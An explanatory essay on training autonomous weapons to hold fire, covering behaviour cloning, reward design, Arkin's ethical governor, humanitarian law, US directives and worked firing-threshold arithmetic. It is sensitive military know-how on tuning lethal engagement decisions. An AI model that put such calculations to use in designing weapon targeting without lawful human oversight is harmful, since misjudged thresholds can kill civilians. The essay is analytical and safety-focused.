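# Teaching Autonomous Military Systems to Hold Fire: Training Data, Rewards and the Evidence for Each

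## What a hold-fire decision is, and how a machine can learn one

Some military machines choose their next action using a rule that software learned from data. When such a machine carries a weapon, its designers have to decide how it should act if the evidence about a target is unclear. A hold-fire decision is a choice not to use lethal force now, though the machine may still take other actions.

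An armed robot guards the gate of a military base at dusk. A car comes up the road at 60 kilometres an hour and passes a stop sign without slowing. The cameras show at least two people inside. The driver may be bringing a bomb to the gate, or a family may have taken a wrong turn. At 300 metres the car is eighteen seconds away. Short of lethal force, the robot can:

- wait a few seconds, in which the car may brake
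- observe more closely, with a thermal camera or a small drone
- warn the driver with lights, a siren or a loudspeaker
- use non-lethal means, such as a barrier or a spike strip
- break off, by pulling back out of the car's path
- refer the case to a human operator and act only on the answer

Each of these options uses up some of the eighteen seconds. A warning is useful because a lost family will probably brake at a siren and an attacker probably will not, though a frightened driver may not brake either. Waiting helps only if a family and an attacker would behave differently in the next few seconds. Referring the decision to an operator requires a working radio link and an answer in time. Breaking off protects the robot but may leave the people behind the gate exposed.

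A system deciding whether to fire can make two errors. A wrongful engagement is firing on a person or object that the system should not have attacked. A missed engagement is holding fire when the target was hostile and firing was lawful and needed. Over-passivity is holding fire even when the evidence and the system's orders clearly call for action. American officials foresaw that a demand for safety could lead designers to make systems over-passive. The glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The firing threshold is the probability at which a system is sure enough that it should fire, and it depends on how harmful each error would be.

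### What a policy is, and two ways to train one

Engineers call the learned rule a policy. It maps what the system observes to what it does. At the gate, the observation includes the car's distance and speed, the camera picture, any reaction to a warning and the orders in force. The policy usually outputs a probability for each available action. For the car at 300 metres, it might assign 0.55 to warning, 0.30 to observing, 0.10 to referral and 0.05 to firing.

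The system then either takes the most likely action, which here is to warn, or draws an action at random in those proportions. With a single random draw, it fires on about one such car in twenty. If it draws again every second and the probabilities stay the same, the chance of a shot within ten seconds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

In most modern policies the function is a neural network, a long calculation with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these until the outputs serve a stated aim. Any tendency to wait when in doubt is spread over the parameters rather than written as a rule, and developers find out how strong it is mainly by testing.

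Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the recorded decisions of a demonstrator, which can be a person or a program. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took, then adjust the policy's parameters so that it gives those actions high probability. The usual measure of error on one example is −ln π(a|o), where π(a|o) is the probability the policy gave to the recorded action a after observation o. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint waited. A policy that gave waiting a probability of 0.2 has an error of 1.61 on that example, and one that gave it 0.8 has an error of 0.22. Training lowers the average error over the whole record.

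A cloned policy reproduces how often soldiers fired or waited in its training examples. If they waited in seven out of ten situations that look the same to the sensors, the best-fitting probability of waiting there is 0.7. The method does not test whether the soldiers were right to fire in the other three. The record usually omits their reasons and anything they could see but the sensors could not. Developers who want more restraint from this method have to change the examples, for instance by oversampling, which means showing the learner hold-fire decisions more often than they occur in the record.

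Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for what happens. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers give 10 points for stopping an attacker, −100 for hitting a civilian and 0 when a harmless car stops or turns away. If the policy fires on a simulated car carrying a family, the algorithm makes firing less likely after similar observations. If the policy warns the car and it stops, the score of 0 is better than the policy's average so far, so the algorithm makes warning more likely. After many thousands of runs, the policy may have become cautious about cars of this kind.

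Whether a machine learns to hold fire depends on choices its designers made beforehand. If the simulator includes no lost families, the machine can learn nothing about them from it. If the scoring leaves out harm to civilians, the policy that fires soonest may well score highest. A machine learns caution from the demonstrators in imitation learning, and from the rewards and the simulated world in reinforcement learning. In both cases the result is learned restraint, a preference for hold-fire decisions that comes from training.

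### Restraint from outside the policy

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and add a separate rule that can block any shot the policy proposes. The rule may forbid fire outside a marked area, near a listed hospital, or without an operator's consent.

The best-known design of this kind is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. When the robot's control software proposes a lethal action, the governor collects evidence about the target and its surroundings and checks it against constraints that people wrote in logical form, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The constraints are either prohibitions or obligations. The robot holds fire by default and may shoot only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation calls for the engagement. If the shot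 passes this check, the governor looks for a weapon, an aim and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within bounds, and the robot holds fire if it finds none.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces saw Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral and did not attack. In the simulation, the governor blocked the strike at the cemetery. The group also proposed an "ethical adaptor" that tracked a value labelled guilt. This value rose when a strike harmed more civilians than the system had estimated, and as it rose, the system lost the use of one class of weapon after another. This is a crude way of learning from outcomes, and it could only make the robot more restrained.

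Arkin argued for such machines partly because a robot does not have to protect its own life. A soldier at the gate who waits too long may die, while a robot can accept the risk and wait. Critics answered that the governor depends on accurate evidence. If the sensors have mislabelled the family as attackers, it will apply its rules correctly but to false information.

There is a good case for using both kinds of restraint. People can read, test and quickly change an external rule, but it covers only the situations its designers foresaw and could describe in terms the sensors can measure. Learned restraint can extend to situations nobody listed, but it is not guaranteed to work, and the rule is a backup for when it fails.

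### The law that restraint serves

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. The fullest treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. A family car is not among the article's examples but plausibly falls under the rule.

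Article 57 adds duties of precaution, several of which closely match the options at the gate. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, which is a reason to observe. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

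The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for "doubt", and its parties interpret the word differently. When it ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. People who train a policy therefore have to decide for themselves how to turn doubt into a probability or a label on a training example.

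About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. Distinction and the basic duty of precaution also bind non-parties as customary law, but the presumption in case of doubt is more contested. The United States long disputed that presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

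Rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when, how and against whom it may use force, are often stricter than the law. They may require a warning first, or a senior officer's approval. They also change, sometimes overnight. A policy trained under last month's rules will keep following them unless its input includes the current rules or its developers retrain it.

### American policy in December 2026

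The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the latest publicly known version is from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Department requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this wording does not require a person to approve each shot.

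One clause of the directive comes close to requiring a hold-fire decision. A system must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The clause would plainly apply to a robot at the gate that is about to fire outside its assigned area. It would apply to a robot that is inside its area but unsure who is in the car only if the commander has made certainty one of the limits. The directive doesn't specify how a policy should acquire restraint, but it asks for evidence from testing, and several of its testing requirements would apply to a learned policy. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system's algorithms on new data. After a change, they must check that critical safety features have not got worse. If a new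 algorithm differs substantially from the approved one, the system may have to go through senior review again.

In that review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A robot that selected people to fire on by itself would need the review, but one that fired only at a car an operator had chosen would not. The directive bans no category of weapon, and advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite added clarifications and a flowchart but no major new limitations. The Congressional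 Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want international regulation of such weapons, or a ban.

An update of Directive 3000.09 is overdue, or has been made out of public view. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December no new text had been publicly reported. The secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but that notice may not be made public.

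The memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also demands systems that are reliable, robust, controllable and "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Learned restraint would be a form of steerability. The Pentagon is also building a command to field such AI systems in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

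### Learned policies in fielded weapons

Machines that fire without a human decision on each shot have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since around 1980, can engage incoming missiles automatically, using criteria that engineers wrote, such as speed and heading. Machine learning came later, mostly for perception. Many drones in the war in Ukraine use trained image recognition to stay on a target over the last stretch of flight, when jamming has cut the link to the operator. The operator has usually already chosen the target. A weapon can also combine a trained classifier with a written rule that permits fire above some level of confidence. The rule then determines when the weapon holds fire, and improving its restraint means changing the threshold or the classifier.

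No government or manufacturer appears to have publicly documented a weapon in service whose trained policy itself weighs firing against waiting or warning. This is weak evidence that none exists, since armed forces have reasons to keep such details secret. Such weapons are also hard to identify because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

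A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The story, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also described a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure. The revision envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and it says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

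The nearest public example of a learned policy in a combat role comes from a test programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2023, software trained by reinforcement learning flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16.

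## When holding fire is the better choice: the decision theory

The robot at the gate has to act before anyone knows who is in the car. Statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a rule for such cases. Let p be the probability that the car is a lawful, hostile target. Let L be the cost of a wrongful engagement and G the cost of a missed one, in the same arbitrary units, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pG. Firing is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than pG, which rearranges to

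p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. With L = 100 and G = 5, it is 100/105, or about 0.952. At p = 0.9 the car is very probably hostile, but firing has an expected loss of 10 and holding has an expected loss of 4.5, so the robot should hold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so L = 20 and G = 1 would give the same value.

Chow (1957), an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, considered designs that could reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow put weights on errors, correct readings and rejections, and looked for the design with the lowest expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form of Chow's rule, in which an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the machine decides only if one class has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that probability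 must be above 80 per cent.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any pair of losses from the two errors and also allowed correct decisions to carry losses. A weapon that correctly fires on an attacker, for example, may injure passers-by. If that harm averages 2 units, the threshold at the gate rises to 100/103, or 0.971. If it averages 5 or more, the robot should never fire, since holding is at least as good whoever is in the car.

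Elkan also warned designers to measure every cost from the same starting point. The invented rewards of 10 points for stopping an attacker, −100 for hitting a civilian and 0 otherwise imply a threshold of 100/110, or 0.909. If designers also subtract 10 points for each attacker who gets through, they count the same loss twice, and the threshold falls to 0.833 although nothing at the gate has changed. Elkan found a related mistake in the cost table of a published German credit dataset. The table listed a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, though the bank's cash is the same after either refusal.

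Chow wrote about machines that read text, and Elkan about loans and card fraud. Their calculations also apply to weapons, but almost all the evidence on how well they work in practice comes from other fields.

### Why one alarm is not enough

The threshold is useful only if p is right, and people often get p wrong by ignoring the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. Suppose 2 per cent of contacts are hostile and a sensor is right 95 per cent of the time on both hostile and harmless contacts. Out of 10,000 contacts, 200 are hostile, and the sensor raises an alarm on 190 of them. It also raises an alarm on 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 190 of the 680 alarms are true, so after one alarm p is 0.28. A robot that fired on every first alarm would fire on more than two harmless contacts for each hostile one.

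Training can introduce the same error. If half the contacts in the training data are hostile, a classifier will learn to output 0.95 after an alarm, which is correct for that data. At a gate where 2 per cent of contacts are hostile, the probability after the same alarm is 0.28. Elkan proved a formula that corrects for the difference. It multiplies the classifier's odds, p/(1 − p), by the odds of a hostile contact in the field and divides by those in the training data. Here the classifier's odds are 19 to 1, the field odds are 1 to 49 and the training odds are even, so the corrected odds are 19 to 49, a probability of 0.28.

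Correcting for a changed base rate works only if the proportion of hostile to harmless cars is all that has changed. Cars of each kind at the gate must still look like those in the training data. This assumption fails if an enemy switches from lorries to family cars, or if a local festival fills the road with unusual vehicles. Developers who oversample one kind of example also change the base rate and need to correct for it.

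### What another look is worth

If the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, each further alarm multiplies the odds by 19. p is 0.28 after one alarm, 0.88 after two in a row and 0.993 after three. The table gives the expected loss for each action with L = 100 and G = 5.

| Alarms in a row | p, independent errors | Cost of firing | Cost of holding | p, if 2% of harmless cars always trigger the sensor |
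|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 72.1 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.47 |

After one alarm, holding is the better immediate choice, with an expected loss of 1.4. If the robot instead takes two more readings and fires only if both are alarms, the expected loss falls to 0.32, of which 0.18 comes from wrongful engagements and 0.14 from missed ones. The robot should therefore take the extra readings if the delay adds less than 1.08 to the expected loss.

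The last column shows what happens when errors are correlated. Suppose that 2 per cent of harmless cars have a feature, perhaps a roof box of a certain shape, that triggers the sensor on every look. The sensor's overall error rate on harmless cars is still 5 per cent, so p after one alarm is unchanged. But after three alarms p is only 0.47, and no number of alarms can raise it much above 0.5, because there are about as many of these cars as there are attackers. A designer who assumed independence would calculate p as 0.993 after three alarms and let the robot fire.

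Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, using an indoor robot that looks for doors and signs. They point out that a stationary robot facing a static scene should expect no new information after a handful of images. Their planner learns how strongly readings from nearby positions are correlated, then weighs the gain from a better viewpoint against the extra travel it requires. In simulation and on a real robot, it detected objects better than the alternatives they tried. At the gate, this favours sending up a drone to see the car from another side rather than taking ten more pictures from the same post.

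A warning also produces a different kind of evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of harmless drivers brake at a siren but only 10 per cent of attackers do. After two correlated alarms, p is 0.47. It drops to 0.10 if the car brakes and rises to 0.80 if the car drives on, which is still well short of the threshold. These figures are invented, and a designer would need to know how often frightened drivers speed up.

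If each reading takes three seconds, the car travels 50 metres closer while the robot waits. This delay matters little after one alarm, when the robot would not fire anyway, but much more after three independent alarms. At that point firing at once has an expected loss of 0.71, and a fourth reading would cut this to 0.28 if the delay carried no risk. But if the delay gives an attacker more than about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the gate, the robot should fire without the fourth reading. G also changes with distance. It is small at 300 metres, where the robot can still reverse a decision to hold, and larger at 50 metres, where the robot may have no later chance to fire. If G rises to 20, the threshold for firing falls to 0.833.

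### Overconfidence

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 95 per cent of the contacts to which it gives a 0.95 probability of being hostile should be hostile. Neural networks often put their probabilities too close to 0 or 1 unless developers correct them. Suppose the system at the gate gives a probability of 0.97 to each car in a group, but only 80 per cent of the cars are hostile. It will fire on them all because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.952, and one in five of those cars will not be hostile. The true expected cost of firing on each car is 20, while that of holding is 4, so the system makes the wrong choice even though its threshold is correct.

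Making L larger is an unreliable remedy. Doubling it to 200 raises the threshold only to 0.976, so a system that gives 0.99 to the same cars will still fire. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to make up for errors in the estimates.

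Calibration matters most near the probability at which the decision changes. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a game in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*. A player can keep 20 dollars, or pay them to open a box that holds either 100 dollars or nothing. Opening the box is worthwhile if the chance of a prize is above 20 per cent. (Canal and colleagues give 25, because they count the 20 dollars as lost when the box holds the prize but not when it is empty, the kind of slip Elkan warned about.) An adviser who says 80 per cent when the chance is 60 therefore doesn't change the player's best choice. At the gate, the system most needs to be able to tell 0.94 from 0.96.

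It is hard to check whether contacts that score near the threshold are hostile as often as their scores imply. To measure a true rate of 95 per cent to within one percentage point either way, testers need about 1,800 such contacts, and they need to know who was in each car. Few contacts are hostile, and nobody may ever learn who was in a car that turned away. Canal and colleagues, whose work the Pentagon funded, list the shortage of such data among the field's main unsolved problems.

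### Ambiguous targets and unfamiliar situations

A system's classification can be uncertain for two different reasons, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if it resembles more than one class in the training data. A fast car that passes a stop sign is ambiguous because both lost families and attackers drive like that. A case is novel if the training data contained little or nothing like it. A funeral procession on tractors might be novel to a classifier trained only on cars and lorries.

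A firing threshold handles ambiguous cases, where a well-calibrated p will be somewhere in the middle, but it may fail completely in novel ones. Many classifiers must divide a total probability of 1 among the classes they know, so if "harmless car" fits the tractors badly, "hostile vehicle" may get 0.99. More time helps in some ambiguous cases but rarely in novel ones, since further pictures of the tractors will be just as unlike the training data. The system needs a separate check of how different a situation is from anything in that data, and a rule to hold fire or call a person if it is too different.

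*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) gives a bound on the reward lost under such a rule, in a related case that does not involve weapons. The method records which situations an expert visits and ends a training run whenever the learner leaves that set. If the expert has probability ξ of visiting an excluded situation during a run, and a run lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, then the best policy within the set earns at most ξH less than the expert. With ξ = 0.01 and H = 100, that is 1 point out of a possible 100.

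Stopping in unfamiliar places therefore sacrifices little performance, provided that a competent expert seldom goes there. In war, however, the enemy influences which situations arise. An attacker who learns that the robot holds fire on anything unfamiliar can approach in an unfamiliar vehicle, and a rule that sacrificed almost no performance in training then makes the robot too passive. This is a good reason to pair the novelty check with a warning, a barrier or a call to an operator, so that the robot can still respond.

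### Referral to a human

Referral fits into the same calculation as a third option with its own loss, R, which covers the operator's attention and the delay. Suppose at first that the operator always answers correctly. With R = 1, referral has a lower expected loss than holding when 5p is more than 1, and a lower expected loss than firing when 100(1 − p) is more than 1. The robot should therefore hold below p = 0.2, refer between 0.2 and 0.99, and fire only above 0.99. The option to refer raises the firing threshold from 0.952 to 0.99. If R is above about 4.8, referral is never worthwhile, because either holding or firing always has a lower expected loss.

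If 30 per cent of referrals get no timely reply over the radio link, and the robot then holds fire, the range for referral shrinks to between 0.29 and 0.975. A jammed link thus makes independent firing look better in the formula, so a designer may want a separate rule that forbids it when the link is jammed. The formula also leaves out the operator's errors, which may increase with tiredness and the number of referrals.

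How many cases go to a person depends on how sure the model usually is. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), researchers trained a small, fast policy to copy a teacher in a video game. In tests on recordings, not live play, they found that with a confidence threshold of 0.9 the policy would handle 90.8 per cent of situations alone and agree with its teacher on 98.4 per cent of them, against 96.1 per cent over all situations. On hospital data, *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.95 gave 98.6 per cent accuracy but left the machine only 0.9 per cent of cases, so people would have to decide the rest. A cautious threshold on a poor sensor would overwhelm the operators at the gate in the same way.

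Some evidence also suggests that a learned system can follow a threshold that people state in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this by telling a model how confident it had to be before answering a question. When the model's confidence was 80 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 76 per cent. The ideal is 80 per cent, so the model was slightly too cautious. It is an open question whether a weapon's policy would follow a stated threshold as closely under time pressure.

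### Learning when to ask

All of this assumes that the designers have set the costs and that the system can estimate p. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that starts with no knowledge in a world where some mistakes are permanent, and includes autonomous weapon accidents among its examples. Most theory of learning by trial and error assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything. If one untested action leads to permanent success and another to permanent disaster, no learner can tell them apart without trying them or being told.

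Plaut and colleagues add a mentor whom the learner can ask for advice at any step. In outline, their algorithm picks an action and then looks through the situations in which the mentor recommended it. If one of them is close enough to the present situation, the learner takes the action, except that it occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor and follows the advice. The key assumption is that if an action was right in one situation, the extra risk of taking it in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two.

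Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the learner's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both shrink towards zero over time. The result holds even when the learner never sees the same situation twice.

The guarantee is still far from usable at a checkpoint. The number of questions the learner asks grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With one measurement and a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, the learner asks on about 3 per cent of steps. With ten measurements it asks on about 53 per cent, and a camera picture contains far more than ten. The method also needs perfect distances between situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They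 say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that a mentor may not always be available. Their model assumes the mentor's answer always arrives before the learner has to act, but an operator with eighteen seconds and a jammed radio cannot promise that. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a mentor who fires too readily will pass that habit on.

### Whether harm can have a number

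The figures of 100 and 5 are invented, and many people would object to any numbers. They would say that a child's life and a breached gate can't be measured in the same unit, and that a machine that trades one against the other treats the child as a quantity, however carefully the figures are chosen. Even people who accept some weighing disagree about the weights. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury.

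Defenders of the calculation reply that designers cannot avoid a ratio by declining to write one down. A system that fires whenever p is above t behaves as if a wrongful engagement were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed one, which is 9 times at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 times at 0.99. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an imaginary autonomous weapon whose classifier has 85 per cent precision on hostile armoured vehicles, so 15 in every 100 vehicles it labels hostile are not. Designers who let it fire on the label alone would be treating a wrongful engagement as at most about 5.7 times as bad as a missed one. The weapon in the paper also checks for civilians, and the weights its software gives to protecting its own force and to proportionality affect whether it engages.

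The reply is right about behaviour, but a commander may insist on 0.99 out of respect for the law or fear of a scandal, without believing that 99 missed attackers are as bad as one dead family. Even if the ratio implied by the rule is nobody's moral opinion, there is a practical case for writing it down, because lawyers and commanders can then argue about it before the system is in use.

Engineers setting these costs would have little to start from. Canal and colleagues give made-up costs for a surveillance drone that chooses which vehicles to follow: 75 for following a civilian, 50 for following a friendly vehicle and 100 for letting an enemy go. If the only doubt is whether a vehicle is enemy or civilian, the drone should follow it when the probability that it is an enemy is above 0.43. This threshold is far lower than the one for firing because a drone can stop following a vehicle. They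 warn that setting such costs is a job for experts and that the real costs are often unknown. They suggest that engineers could estimate the costs by asking people which of two actions they prefer.

Critics have a further rejoinder, which seems to me the strongest point in the dispute: a legal prohibition is not a price.

The formula justifies firing on almost anyone if G is large enough. If the gate protects a headquarters and G is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.09, and under the formula the robot should fire on a car that is ten times more likely to be harmless than hostile. The presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I, by contrast, holds however valuable the protected site is. A reward that only subtracts points for a wrongful engagement has the same flaw as the formula, because enough points elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

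The rejoinder applies less well to harm to bystanders near a lawful target, because the law prohibits civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Someone therefore has to weigh the harm against the advantage, with or without numbers.

A designer can respect the prohibition and still use the arithmetic by setting a floor for p that no value of G can lower. The robot then fires only if p is above both the floor and L/(L + G). With a floor of 0.95, the robot holds fire at any p up to 0.95, even if G is 1,000, and a smaller G or a larger L can still raise the threshold above 0.95. The floor sets how much doubt about a target is acceptable, so a state that reads "doubt" as "substantial doubt", as the United Kingdom does, could defend a lower floor than one that takes the word at face value.

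## What changing the mix of examples does to a copied policy

A policy that copies recorded decisions does not estimate p or weigh costs, so developers can make it fire less readily by changing the mix of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers at a checkpoint fired on 90 of 100 cars that looked alike to the sensors and held fire on the other 10. A policy trained by behaviour cloning would assign such a car a firing probability of 0.9, and if it takes the more likely action, it will fire. If developers put 20 copies of each hold-fire record into the training data, the data will contain 90 shots and 200 holds. The firing probability then drops to 90/290, or 0.31, and the policy holds fire.

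The general rule comes from the training error. Let q be the share of similar cases in which the soldiers fired, k the number of copies of each hold-fire example, and x the firing probability that the policy learns. Up to a constant factor, the average error is

−q ln x − k(1 − q) ln(1 − x)

and it is smallest when

x / (1 − x) = (1/k) × q / (1 − q)

Repeating the hold-fire examples k times divides the learned odds of firing by k. A policy that fires when its learned probability of firing is above 0.5 then needs a recorded firing frequency above k/(k + 1). With k = 20 this threshold is 0.952, the same as when a wrongful engagement is treated as 20 times as bad as a missed one. Elkan's work on cost-sensitive learning generalizes this rule to any pair of thresholds.

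| Share of cases in which soldiers fired | Learned firing probability, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule assumes that the policy takes the more likely action. A policy that samples its actions in proportion to their probabilities would still fire on 31 per cent of the cars in the third row. The rule also assumes that the designers add up the hold-fire options before comparing them with firing. Suppose the soldiers fired in 94 cases, warned in 3 and waited in 3. With k = 20, the training mix becomes 94 shots, 60 warnings and 60 waits. Firing has a probability of only 0.44, but it is the most likely single action, so a policy that picks the most likely action fires.

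### Firing frequency is not the probability of a threat

The cost threshold applies to p, the chance that the car is hostile, but the oversampling rule applies to q, the share of records in which soldiers fired on such a car. p and q can differ widely. Suppose the rules of engagement required an officer's approval, which arrived in time for only 60 per cent of the cars that were almost certainly hostile. Then q is 0.6 although p is 0.99, and repeating each hold-fire record 20 times (k = 20) gives the policy a 0.07 probability of firing, which makes it over-passive. Now suppose that soldiers fired on every fast car in the week after a bombing, and half of those cars carried families. Then q is 1 and p is 0.5, and the policy fires whatever the value of k, because there are no hold-fire records to repeat.

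A consistent demonstrator causes the same difficulty. If every soldier fires exactly when the car seems more than 80 per cent likely to be hostile, then q is 1 just above that point and 0 just below it, and repetition cannot move the policy's threshold away from 0.8. Repetition matters only where soldiers disagreed with each other or were inconsistent themselves. With k = 20, the policy fires only in situations where more than 95 per cent of them did. A commander might well want that rule because it protects against one soldier's haste, but it does not protect against a mistake that the whole unit shares. Developers could train on p itself if the records showed who was in each car, but the records seldom do.

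Rebalancing the examples is still worthwhile because a low overall error can hide a large error on a rare kind of behaviour. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) prove in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* that if a kind of behaviour makes up a share ρ of the data, its average error can be as high as the overall error divided by ρ. Suppose hold-fire examples are 2 per cent of the data and the overall error is 0.05. The error on the hold-fire examples could be as high as 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.08 for the right action. If repeating those examples raises their share to half, the same overall error guarantees a typical probability of at least 0.90 for the right action.

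Repeating examples adds no new situations, however. Parekh and colleagues taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, using 63 demonstrations. When they cut the demonstrations for one position from 21 to 9 and replaced them with demonstrations for the other two, the arm succeeded less often at the neglected position. Repeating the nine until each position had an equal share brought success close to that of the balanced data on the left and in the middle. On the right, where a switch often blocks the arm, success was significantly lower than with the balanced data. They attributed this to overfitting, which means learning the details of a few examples instead of the general skill. By analogy, a policy that sees nine ambulances twenty times each may learn to hold fire only for those nine ambulances.

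Some hold-fire records are also mistakes, so someone has to read them before they are repeated in the training data. A soldier may have held fire because the radio was dead or because they were looking the other way, and repeating that record trains the policy to copy the mistake. A method called Remix gives more weight to behaviours that the policy fits worse than a reference policy does. When Parekh and colleagues gave it 60 good demonstrations and 30 clumsy ones, it raised the clumsy share from 33 to 53 per cent, and the robot arm picked up fewer blocks than it did with no rebalancing.

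### Weights that wear off

Engineers usually multiply the error on each hold-fire example by k instead of storing k copies, which in theory has the same effect. In large neural networks, the effect can disappear during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but made almost no difference after 1,000 passes through the data. On an average test picture, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

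Weights set how much each training error counts, but a large network may make no errors on its training data. The checkpoint example assumed 100 cars that looked exactly alike. Real camera pictures always differ, so the network can learn that soldiers held fire on the car with the dented wing and fired on the one without it. It then fits every record almost perfectly, and the weights have little effect. Contradictory records do not prevent this. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of the labels, the network fitted even the false labels, and the weights still had little effect.

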